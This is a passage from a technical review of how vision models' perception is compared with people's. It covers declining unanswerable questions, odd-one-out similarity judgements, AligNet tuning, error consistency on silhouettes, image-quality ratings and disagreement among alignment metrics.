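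Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, did compare models with people, using videos of indoor scenes instead of single photographs. Annotators wrote 1,636 questions that the footage could not settle. People declined 91.2% of them, and the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8%. The gap depended heavily on the type of question:

| Reason to decline | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
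|---|---|---|
| The footage lacks the information, such as a room's area | 99.1% | 86.3% |
| The question assumes something false, such as a teddy bear that isn't there | 94.2% | 39.7% |
| The question could refer to several objects, such as two white cabinets | 88.6% | 4.4% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | 75.2% | 15.1% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. These figures also don't count unnecessary refusals, so a system that declined every question would score 100%. When a quarter of people answer a question of taste, a model that always declines it follows the benchmark's rule more strictly than people do.

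A similar difference arises for images that people disagree about. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) requires a model to decline both when the evidence is missing and when several answers are equally defensible. People don't necessarily decline in the second case. In the entailment study, annotators were confident even though they disagreed with one another. Someone who sees a cat in the blurred photograph will usually say "cat", unaware that others see a dog. To test whether a model declines as people do, researchers would have to ask both the same open question, without suggesting that they can refuse, and record how often each declines.

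## Comparing judgements of similarity

The measures described so far compare what people and models call an image, or whether they decline to name it. People can also judge how similar images are without naming them. These judgements matter when a model sorts a photo library or finds products that look like a shopper's picture. In studies of similarity judgements, "accuracy" means agreement with people.

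### Choosing the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, an observer sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

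The tester works out a model's choice from its representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image. ViT-B, a common transformer, uses 768 numbers. Suppose a much simpler model uses two, one for how animal-like the object looks and one for how sandy the background is:

fox = (1, 1), cat = (1, 0), starfish = (0.5, 1.5)

To get the similarity of two images, the tester multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers and adds the results. The most similar pair belongs together, and the third image is the odd one out. A formula also turns the similarities into probabilities:

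P(cat is the odd one out) = exp(s(fox, starfish) ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(s ÷ T) over all three pairs

Here s is the similarity of a pair, and T is a temperature, which makes the probabilities more even as it rises but never changes the model's first choice. With T = 1:

| Pair | Similarity | Image left over | Probability that it is the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | Cat | 0.63 |
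| Fox and cat | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | Starfish | 0.23 |
| Cat and starfish | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | Fox | 0.14 |

The model's score is the share of triplets (sets of three images) on which its choice matches the human one. Guessing gives 33%. The best-known data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects, with 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. About 30 people judged each of 1,000 extra triplets, and one person's choice matched the most common choice of the others about two thirds of the time. A score of 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling set by human agreement.

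### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares people with a model across every pair of images in a set. The researcher makes one table of how similar people find each pair and another of how similar the model's representations of them are, then calculates the rank correlation between the two tables. People either rate the pairs from 0 to 10 or arrange the images on a screen so that similar ones lie close together.

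Suppose people rate the fox and cat 8, the fox and starfish 3, and the cat and starfish 2. The invented model has the first two pairs in the opposite order, so two of the three ranks are off by one. With d for the difference in rank and n for the number of pairs,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5

A real study has far more pairs, since 100 images make 4,950. The comparison uses only the order of the pairs, so the ratings and the model's similarities don't need a common scale.

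The result also depends on which layer of the model the researcher uses, since each layer has its own representation. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched people best at their final layer, but transformers trained on images and text matched people best at their middle layers. Reporting each model's best layer is reasonable if the researcher chooses it on one set of images and scores it on another, because otherwise a model with more layers has more chances to score well by luck.

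### Image-quality ratings and small visual differences

Foxes and starfish differ in many ways at once. To test a model's sense of small differences, researchers can make several degraded copies of one photograph and ask people to rate their quality. If the model sees small differences as people do, its distance between the original and a copy should grow as the rating falls. Here is an invented example:

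| Copy | Average rating (1 to 5) | Model's distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Light compression | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Mild blur | 3.8 | 0.20 |
| Fine noise | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Strong blur | 2.1 | 0.35 |

The model puts only the last two copies in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8 (with the sign reversed, because a larger distance should mean a lower rating). This mismatch suggests that the model is too sensitive to noise.

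This method assumes that the original looks best. However, people can prefer a copy with extra contrast even though it is less similar to the original, so testers who want to measure preferences should ask about them directly, as Mehmood and colleagues did.

A model that groups objects as people do may still judge altered images differently. *MAME* used feedback from people to explore altered images that look the same as the original, and found that models matched people well on high-level features but not in low-level processing. One suggested reason is that the first filters of ResNet-50 cover only 7 × 7 pixels, so they miss gradual changes across an image. Larger transformers also tend to match people's ratings of image quality less well than smaller ones.

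### AligNet and the Levels test

Lampinen and Greff explain that large models tuned directly on the THINGS choices, to make their similarities more human, quickly overfit to so few images and lose earlier skills. AligNet, the method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), avoids this by using one model to teach others.

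The researchers first made a linear adjustment to the representation of SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and text, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This raised its agreement with the THINGS choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used the adjusted model as a teacher to judge 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Finally, they tuned other models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for changing their original settings too much.

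To test the results, they collected a new set of odd-one-out choices called Levels. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473, mostly excluding those who failed attention checks or missed too many trials. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people saw each triplet. The triplets test three levels of abstraction:

| Level | The three images | Models before tuning | Models after tuning | Human-human agreement |
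|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | From three different categories | 35.5% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | All from one category | 40.8% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | Two from one category, one from another | 70.4% to 93.7% | 93.1% to 94.2% | 89.2% |

These ranges cover seven models and come from the paper's supplement; some ranges in the main text differ. ViT-L, an ImageNet classifier, gained the most. Before tuning, it agreed with people on 93.7% of the class-boundary triplets but only 35.5% of the coarse ones, barely better than guessing. Its training had taught it to separate categories but not which categories are more alike, for example that a dog is more like a fish than like a lorry.

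On the coarse and class-boundary triplets, the tuned models score above the human-human figure, but a model can do this just by making the most popular choice each time. The researchers compared each model with the majority of all five participants, and each person with the majority of the other four. Suppose 60% of people would choose one image in every triplet and 40% another. A model that always makes the more popular choice would match the majority of five people 68% of the time, while a typical person would match the majority of the other four only 53% of the time (with ties broken at random).

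Some of the improvement did not depend on human judgements. Training with the original teacher, before its adjustment to the human judgements in THINGS, still raised ViT-L's agreement on coarse triplets from 35.5% to 57.8%, about two thirds of its full gain. For DINOv2, however, the unadjusted teacher lowered agreement from 57.4% to 49.4%, while the adjusted one raised it to 68.6%. Human judgements made less difference on fine triplets, where ViT-L reached 57.5% without them and 59.5% with them. This makes sense because THINGS, with only one photograph of each object, contains little information about differences within a category.

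Tuning also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 after. Response time is only a rough sign of people's uncertainty, since its correlation with disagreement among people on these triplets was 0.325.

The supplement also reports results for two vision-language models, which the researchers asked to pick the least similar image. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 61.3% of the coarse triplets, 61.3% of the fine ones and 89.9% of the class-boundary ones. Without any tuning on similarity judgements, it came close to human-human agreement at two of the three levels, though it scored below the AligNet models on coarse triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

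Robustness improved, but unevenly. The models improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when learning new categories from one labelled example per category. Every model also improved on four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

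The average gains were only 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and the SigLIP models became slightly worse on these images. The researchers conclude that AligNet gives models clearer concepts but doesn't help when corruption or artistic style causes the error. They also acknowledge that their models ignore how people's similarity judgements depend on context and differ between individuals and cultures.

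### Why a fitted score may not identify the right model

Researchers often adjust a model's representation to human judgements before scoring it. The invented model shows how much this can change. Doubling its first number and halving its second gives

fox = (2, 0.5), cat = (2, 0), starfish = (1, 0.75)

The fox and cat now have a similarity of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the fox and starfish and 2.0 for the cat and starfish. The model now picks the starfish as the odd one out, as people do, and its rank correlation with their ratings rises from 0.5 to 1, although the network itself has not changed. A full linear adjustment can also combine the numbers with one another, so it has more than a million adjustable weights for a model with 1,024 numbers per image.

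In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) examined how such fitting affects comparisons between models. They scored 20 varied vision models on the THINGS choices. Without fitting, the models matched people's choices on 36.9% to 53.7% of triplets, and with full fitting on 50.7% to 59.6%. Fitting also changed the ranking. VGG19, an older classifier, fell from 3rd place to 11th, while SimCLR, a model trained without labels, rose from 17th to 5th. After fitting, no model was significantly better than all the others.

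A higher score might mean that fitting had revealed a real resemblance to people. To check, Avitan and Golan ran a test in which they knew the right answer:

1. They fitted each model to about 4.5 million human choices, then set its temperature so that its artificial responses would vary as much as people's.
2. They picked one model and used its probabilities to generate artificial choices for new triplets.
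3. They fitted all 20 original models to these choices from scratch, including the one that had produced them.
4. They scored every model on images left out of the fitting and checked whether the source of the data came first.

They did this 600 times for each dataset size, using each model as the source 30 times. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand triplets, the procedure succeeded less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, its success rate stayed below 80%.

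The mistakes followed a pattern. A version of CLIP often came first on data that other models had produced, and four models ranked worse than second on average on their own data. Reducing every model to 500 numbers didn't help, so the main problem wasn't that models with longer lists of numbers have more weights to adjust. The procedure also couldn't reliably identify broader types of model. With 30 models, it was right only about 74% of the time about whether the source had learned from labels, from images alone or from images with text.

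The errors were more common when fitting had greatly changed the source model's similarities. A model that starts far from human judgements needs a large adjustment to predict them, so its artificial choices reflect the adjustment as well as the model. Another model that started closer to human judgements may reproduce those choices more easily than the source can. Fitting also made the models' similarities more alike, which made the models harder to distinguish. The source was also harder to identify when its adjusted representation varied in many independent ways.

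A good score after fitting therefore shows only that a linear rule can predict people's choices from the model's numbers. The model's own similarities may still differ from people's, and a close runner-up may resemble people as much as the winner does, or more. An 80% success rate would still be far better than guessing, but few studies have millions of judgements. Real comparisons are also harder than this test because human perception, the true source of the judgements, isn't one of the candidates.

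Avoiding fitting altogether makes models easier to tell apart, but they then predict people less well. Avitan and Golan recommend running a simulation like theirs to find out whether a planned comparison can identify the right model. They also suggest three ways to improve the comparison:

- **Choose more revealing images.** Triplets on which the models disagree, or images unlike those used for fitting, separate models better than random ones.
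- **Restrict the adjustment.** Researchers could limit it using knowledge of biology or of how much people differ, or stop features from cancelling each other out.
- **Build better models.** If training produces human-like similarities directly, a large adjustment afterwards is unnecessary.

The first suggestion is the easiest to adopt, since researchers can find such triplets before they recruit anyone.

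The objection matters less for AligNet's main claim. AligNet's teacher model does depend on a linear adjustment, but the researchers tested the tuned models on new images and new people without refitting them. The Levels scores are therefore good evidence that the tuned models predict human choices, which may be enough for a product, but not that the original networks organised images as people do.

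### Maps of the regions that people and models use

A related measure compares which parts of an image matter to people and to a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes maps from ClickMe, an online game that identifies the parts of a photograph that reveal its category. These maps mostly cover the object, especially its front or face, and not the background. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) correlates them with maps of the regions that influence a model, then divides the result by the correlation between two halves of the participants, which was 0.66.

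Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, use the overlap between two regions instead:

overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

If a person's region covers 100 pixels, the model's covers 60 and they share 40, the overlap is 40 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.33. A second score measures whether the model's most important point lies inside the human region.

These maps can reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. Bang and colleagues trained three models to detect smiles, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%. The most important point was on the mouth in 84% of images for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose.

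But the scores depend heavily on the method used to make the model's map. Across a large set of ImageNet models, the overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one common method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another. The first method also produced blocky maps for transformers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of convolutional networks. The "human" regions for ImageNet were boxes drawn around the objects, which show where an object is but not which parts of it people use. Region maps are therefore more useful for finding suspicious behaviour, such as a smile detector that ignores mouths, than for ranking models.

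### Matching the measure to the task

Image search and grouping depend directly on similarity, so odd-one-out scores suit them well. A shop that suggests similar chairs needs fine triplets from its own catalogue, because a model that separates chairs from tables perfectly can still suggest chairs that look nothing alike to shoppers. A photo library that sorts pictures into broad themes needs coarse triplets. Representational similarity analysis is also useful for the photo library, since it tests the arrangement of the whole collection.

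Quality ratings suit tasks that depend on what people will notice, such as deciding how far a website can compress its photographs or whether a scratch makes a product look damaged. Accuracy is the right measure when an inspection model must find any faint crack that could make a product unsafe, whether or not people would see it.

None of these scores guarantees that a model will give the same answers as people. A classifier's final step converts the representation into a category, and similarity scores usually ignore that step. Two classifiers could therefore share a representation and get identical similarity scores, but switch from "duck" to "rabbit" at different points. A model may also place a zebra close to a horse and far from a car, as people do, and still call the zebra a horse. If a shop's model both suggests similar chairs and tells blind customers what each chair is made of,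 the shop has to test those descriptions separately.

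## Whether more accurate models respond more like people

The evidence suggests that models tend to respond more like people as their accuracy on a task rises, but that this trend mostly stops once they are more accurate than people.

### What larger training sets changed

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on the 17 model-vs-human datasets. People did better than models on five of them, which contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. On these five, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency (κ) with people. On the other twelve, models had overtaken people, and the more accurate models were no more consistent with people than the less accurate ones.

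The biggest gains came from more training images, not from new network designs. On sketches, a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images made errors more like people's than like standard networks'. But a large training set wasn't enough by itself, since Noisy Student had a low κ despite training on 300 million images. CLIP, which trained on 400 million, came close to people on every overall measure.

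To find out what made CLIP different, the researchers relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a standard network on the new labels, but this didn't make the network more robust. Training the standard network with CLIP's method also gave poor results. CLIP's advantage seemed to depend on combining that method with a transformer. Across all 17 datasets, a substantial gap in κ remained between people and every model.

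### Forty-five models on silhouettes

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi tested much newer models on 80 of the same silhouettes, half of the original set. The models were 15 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, along with seven open vision-language models and 23 closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model chose one of 16 names for each silhouette. The ten people in the original experiment had averaged 71.9%.

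Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than that, but only four of them reached the human-human ceiling, a κ of 0.489. The other 30 had a median κ of about 0.38. The first four models below are the ones that reached the ceiling:

| | Accuracy | κ with the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
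| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier | 76.2% | 0.218 |

Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38. If you pick two models at random, there is a 37% chance that the more accurate one has the lower κ. Even this weak relationship depends on the models that are less accurate than people. Among the 34 that are more accurate, the rank correlation in the published scores is almost exactly zero. In 2021 the silhouettes were one of the five datasets on which accuracy predicted κ. By 2026 most models were more accurate than people on the silhouettes, and among those models accuracy no longer predicted κ.

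Newer versions weren't reliably more human-like either. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 had κ values of 0.431, 0.589, 0.329 and 0.389, although their accuracies differed by only five percentage points.

With 80 images, though, the four models aren't clearly separated from the rest. A single silhouette that most people misread can move κ by about 0.03, and another four models were within 0.02 of the ceiling. Even the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling. The count of four out of 34 is therefore uncertain, but the lack of any trend across the 34 models doesn't depend on it.

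"More accurate than people" also needs qualifying, because the people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The encoders also had an advantage because the researchers gave them the other half of the silhouettes as examples of each category. The vision-language models got no such examples.

### How much of the gap comes from the measure

A difference in accuracy between a model and people limits how high κ can be, so a model that becomes more accurate than people could seem less human-like for that reason alone. Athreya and Malladi reject this explanation in their appendix. They argue that accuracy determines a model's average success but not its covariance with people's success, on which κ depends.

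When every answer is either right or wrong, a model's accuracy limits how much the correctness of its answers can vary. A model that names every silhouette correctly has zero covariance with people, so its κ is zero. With people at 71.9% accuracy, κ cannot exceed 0.78 for a model at 80%, or 0.66 for one at 83.8%.

Still, the cap can't be the main reason that most models fell short of 0.489. GPT-5.4 Pro was the most accurate of the 45 models and still reached that level, although its score covers only 74 silhouettes because six of its replies were unusable. Models with the same accuracy also have the same cap, yet their κ values differ widely. ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 both named 61 of the 80 silhouettes correctly, but their κ values were 0.218 and 0.510.

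Extra accuracy can lower κ even before a model reaches the cap. A hypothetical observer gives a rough idea of how much. This observer finds the same silhouettes hard as people do and responds just as erratically, but finds every silhouette a little easier than they do. In a standard statistical model of test difficulty, set to match the human results, the observer's κ with people falls from 0.49 at 72% accuracy to about 0.46 at 80% and 0.42 at 84%.

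A typical model among the 30 that did not reach the ceiling has an accuracy of 80% and a κ of 0.38. Its extra accuracy would then explain a little over a quarter of its shortfall, compared with about half for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an accuracy of 83.8%. These estimates assume that skill makes all the silhouettes easier by the same amount, but they suggest that the dissociation is real and that the raw scores exaggerate it for the most accurate models.

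### Being human-like on one task and not on another

The study's other three tasks can't show whether more accurate models respond more like people. Two are odd-one-out tasks, one with chart colours and one with photographs of objects. Both use people's choices as the reference labels, so accuracy and human alignment are the same number. In the third, a model counts the colours in a scatterplot, and the researchers had no individual human answers to compare with its counts.

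The tasks show that a model can resemble people in one respect and not in another, so one task isn't enough to determine which models see as people do. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ on silhouettes but agreed with people on only 40.4% of the object triplets, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position. GPT-5.5 did best on those triplets, at 56.2%, followed by GPT-5 Nano, the smallest closed model in the study, at 54.6%. On the colour triplets, GPT-5.4 scored 45.0% and GPT-5.4 Pro 76.7%.

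### When better classifiers match people's ratings less well

More accurate models can also match people's judgments of image quality less closely. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) took vision transformers from a public collection of more than 50,000 that differ in size and training. They correlated each transformer's distances between original and distorted pictures with people's quality ratings in TID2013, a set of 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths.

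Larger transformers matched people's ratings less well. Training on each image more times also worsened the match, most of all in the largest models. Using 13 million different training images instead of 1.3 million made little difference when the total amount of training stayed the same. Overall, the more accurately a transformer classified ImageNet photographs, the less its distances resembled people's ratings.

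The researchers attribute the effect of repetition to overfitting, or learning the training images too closely. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because two standard remedies for it also made models respond less like people. One of them, data augmentation, trains a model on altered copies of each image.

A simpler explanation is that training a model to classify images teaches it to ignore changes that people notice. A blurred photograph of a dog has the same label as a sharp one, so a good classifier should represent the two as nearly the same, while a person rating their quality should tell them apart. If so, the trade-off comes from what these models were trained to do, and it needn't apply to a model that also learns to describe or compare pictures. All the transformers in the study were classifiers, and the collection dates from 2021.

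### Training for more than correct labels

If the training goal matters this much, researchers should vary it while keeping everything else the same. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* did this in May 2026. Its models learn from two goals at once. The discriminative goal is to give the correct label, and the generative goal is to learn what real images look like. A setting called α controls the mix:

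training goal = (1 − α) × discriminative goal + α × generative goal

Both goals use the same scores, one for each category. Suppose a network gives one image 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and gives another image 5 and 3. The scores differ by 2 for both images, so both have an 88% probability of "dog". But the second image has higher scores overall, so the network rates it as about seven times more likely to be a real image. Ordinary training doesn't use the overall level of the scores.

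The researchers trained 11 versions, from α = 0 (labels only) to α = 1 (images only), and compared them with people on six tests:

| Test | Best α | Result at or near the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 | 57.5% on detecting visible differences, against 58.4% for the best label-trained network |
| Glossiness of surfaces | 0.5 | Closer to people than either of two earlier models |
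| Spread of human labels on small photographs | 0.8 | Closer to people than either extreme |
| Errors on altered photographs | 0.5 to 0.6 | Higher κ than either extreme, but lower than large image generators |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.5 to 0.6 | Close to 70% of choices by shape, against about 96% for people |
| Regions that matter for recognition | 0.3 | Closer to people than either extreme |

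Mixed training matched people best on every test. It is unsurprising that α = 1 never won, because a network that never learns to name categories will do badly on tests of naming, and several of the tests involve naming. On the shape test, networks kept choosing shape more often as α increased, so mixed training seems to win there only because the comparison also counts accuracy. The more useful finding is that training for correct labels alone never matched people best.

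No single mixture was best on all six tests, so a developer would still have to decide which human trait matters. The result shows that the training goal can affect alignment when the design and data stay the same. But the networks were small by current standards, so a frontier model might not gain from the same training.

### Recognising objects by their outline

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 seems to contradict Athreya and Malladi's silhouette results. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some pictures were plain silhouettes and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed its overall outline.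 No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did consistently worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, goes too far in presenting this as a structural problem that more data or larger models won't solve. In the 45-model study, 21 of the 23 closed models named silhouettes more accurately than people did, so networks in general don't lack the ability.

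Several differences could explain the disagreement. Choosing among 16 names is easier than choosing among 48, and Athreya and Malladi's participants saw each picture only briefly. The models probably matter too, since Voss describes networks that associate local patterns with labels, which fits image classifiers better than the vision-language models that did best in August. The *iScience* result therefore supports the narrower claim that a wide range of networks still use outlines less well than people do, but it doesn't show that this holds for the strongest models of 2026.

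### Passing for a person

Instead of comparing answers image by image, researchers can ask whether anyone can tell a model's answers from a person's. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran 72,191 such tests with 1,916 human judges. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026, and the figures here come from the manuscript of September 2025. A judge saw one response at a time and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. The researchers averaged two success rates:

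detectability = ½ × (share of human responses judged human + share of machine responses judged machine)

Detectability is 1 if judges can always tell a model's responses from a person's, and 0.5 if they do no better than guessing. In three vision tasks, people and models named an image's main colour, listed three things they saw in it, or moved their gaze around it. Detectability was 0.58 for naming colours, 0.58 for listing objects and about 0.57 for gaze. GPT-4o, which did all the study's tasks without special training, scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Its score of 0.44 was for listing objects, where judges were wrong more often than right.

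The paper concludes that a model's ability to imitate people has little to do with its standard performance scores. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin, since it comes from one task, writing captions, with nine models. A model called GIT had better caption scores than one called BLIP, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for a person's. Those scores measure how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote, so they aren't a pure test of accuracy. On another task, listing objects, the model that fooled judges most often also did very well on standard measures.

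A model can also fool a judge without responding as people do. A judge can find the list "dog, grass, ball" perfectly human even if most people would have mentioned the child in the picture first. A simple classifier trained on the lists of objects recognised 90% of the human ones and 72% of the machine ones, so the lists differed in ways that judges missed. Judges could hardly tell human eye movements from machine ones. When the researchers laid one recorded gaze path over unrelated pictures, judges were right only half the time.

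### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and 316 include an image. The researchers chose questions that were easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong during the test's development. They gave 18 models six tries at each question.

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on this measure, which occasional failures lower sharply. For example, a model that answers a question correctly on five of six tries has a single-try score of 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries contain no mistake, so its consistency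 score is 33%.

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning hardly helped with visual questions. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

We can't conclude that people are more consistent than these models, because each person answered a question only once. On the original question in each group, a person was right 90.8% of the time. If the errors were random, a person would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time, far less often than the top models. Inconsistency doesn't by itself make a model unlike a person, though it is a problem for anyone who relies on the model.

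The better evidence of a difference is that people and models tend to get different kinds of questions wrong. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while models scored 98% and 83% respectively. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, but these tasks were among the models' weakest.

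The size of that correlation is not very reliable, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed, people worked without calculators, and the human figures cover 315 candidate questions while the models' figures cover only the final 136. Kelly and colleagues also found that questions all four people solved were no easier for models than questions three of the four solved. With only four people, one careless mistake can move a question from the first group to the second.

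The models tended to fail on the same questions. In groups where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed tries, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the group. Geirhos and colleagues also found in 2021 that networks of very different designs shared most of their errors on sketches.

### Why the findings differ, and which apply to current models

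Much of the conflict comes from whether the models were less or more accurate than people. A model that recognises few silhouettes fails on many that people find easy, so almost any improvement makes its responses more like theirs. Once a model is more accurate than people, improving further means recognising images that people get wrong, which makes its responses less like theirs. The five datasets from 2021 and the weaker models of 2026 show the first effect, while the twelve other datasets and the 34 models above human accuracy are consistent with the second.

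The remaining differences in results come from the tasks each study uses. Ignoring blur helps a model classify images but hurts it when it has to rate their quality. A model's list of objects can pass as a person's even if most people would list different objects. AligNet, which tuned models on similarity judgements, shows that developers can also improve alignment directly, without relying on gains in accuracy.

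Athreya and Malladi tested the newest models with a published κ in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For that generation, accuracy above the human level barely predicts whether a model fails on the same silhouettes as people. A few models exceed human accuracy and also fail on the same silhouettes, so a model doesn't have to give up one for the other. The claims that better classifiers match quality ratings less well and that mixed training helps are based on much smaller or older networks.

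Kelly and colleagues made the only comparison between people and the strongest models of late 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, and it is too coarse to give a κ. A better test would take little work, because the images and human responses for all 17 model-vs-human datasets are public. But because they are public, a model may have been trained on the images and their labels, which would raise its accuracy without making its errors more like people's. A tester should therefore add some new images and check that they give similar results to the public ones.

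## Putting the measures into an evaluation report

A developer may want to publish human-alignment scores next to accuracy so that buyers can compare models, but the available measures often rank models differently, and some scores are easy to raise without improving the model's perception. Current laws and technical standards give little guidance because they are mostly about correct answers.

### Measures of alignment often disagree

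*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) examined whether models that score well on one measure of alignment also score well on others. It relied mainly on Brain-Score, which includes behavioural measures, such as κ, and neural measures of how well a model predicts activity in the visual areas of primate brains. Across 80 models with scores on all 69 measures, the average correlation between two measures was 0.198. With a correlation that low, two measures put a random pair of models in the same order only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

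Measures that used the same data agreed much better. For example, the behavioural measures based on the model-vs-human images correlated strongly with one another. Odd-one-out scores were more closely related to how well a model predicted the first visual area of the brain than to the other behavioural measures. The match between models' and people's maps of important image regions was not significantly related to any other measure. These last two results are tentative because they come from only 42 models, 25 of which were variants of three designs.

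Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment has several dimensions, if the measures are sound. Noise could also explain the disagreement between measures, because unreliable scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. By the usual correction for noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would look like 0.2 if both measures had a reliability of 0.5. For a true correlation of 0.8 to look like 0.2, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.25, and the κ ranking that Klein and colleagues resampled was far steadier than such a low reliability would suggest. Noise therefore probably explains some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

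Another problem with measuring agreement with brain data is that many models tie. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who watched three-second videos. It counted a model as tied with the best if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. Several models tied for most brain regions, and the highest scorers included both CLIP and V-JEPA 2, a model that learned to fill in hidden parts of videos. Scans of more people might separate some of them, since ten people give wide intervals. On one measure, however, the best models already predicted a person's scans as well as another person's scans did, which leaves little room to distinguish them on that measure.

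The researchers propose a stricter test, which checks whether a model of one visual region reproduces that region's pattern of relations to the other regions, since this pattern is stable from person to person. No model reproduced it as well as another person's brain did, and the V-JEPA models, which had scored highest on the usual measures, did badly for most regions.

Evaluation reports for most products can leave out brain measures. Someone who relies on a model's description of a chart is affected by the description, not by how the model's internal activity compares with a brain scan. A developer needs brain data only to support a claim that the model works like the human visual system.

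### A single score or a profile

Brain-Score's overall ranking uses the plain average of a model's neural and behavioural scores. Behavioural scores vary more, so they largely determine the ranking. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores alone accounted for 95% of the variation in overall scores, and neural scores alone for 33%. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural measures.

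The researchers tried two other ways of combining the scores. One expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model before averaging. The other averages the model's ranks. An invented example shows how each method can pick a different winner:

| Model | Behavioural score | Neural score | Plain average | Average in standard deviations | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
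| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.45** | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.14 | **2** |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | **0.78** | 2.5 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | −0.18 | 3 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −1.20 | 5 |

A ranks first on a plain average because behavioural scores are more spread out. C ranks first when scores are standardised by their standard deviations, because its neural score is far above the others. B, which is second on both measures, ranks first when ranks are averaged, because ranks ignore how large the gaps are. Standardised scores also change whenever someone adds a model to the comparison.

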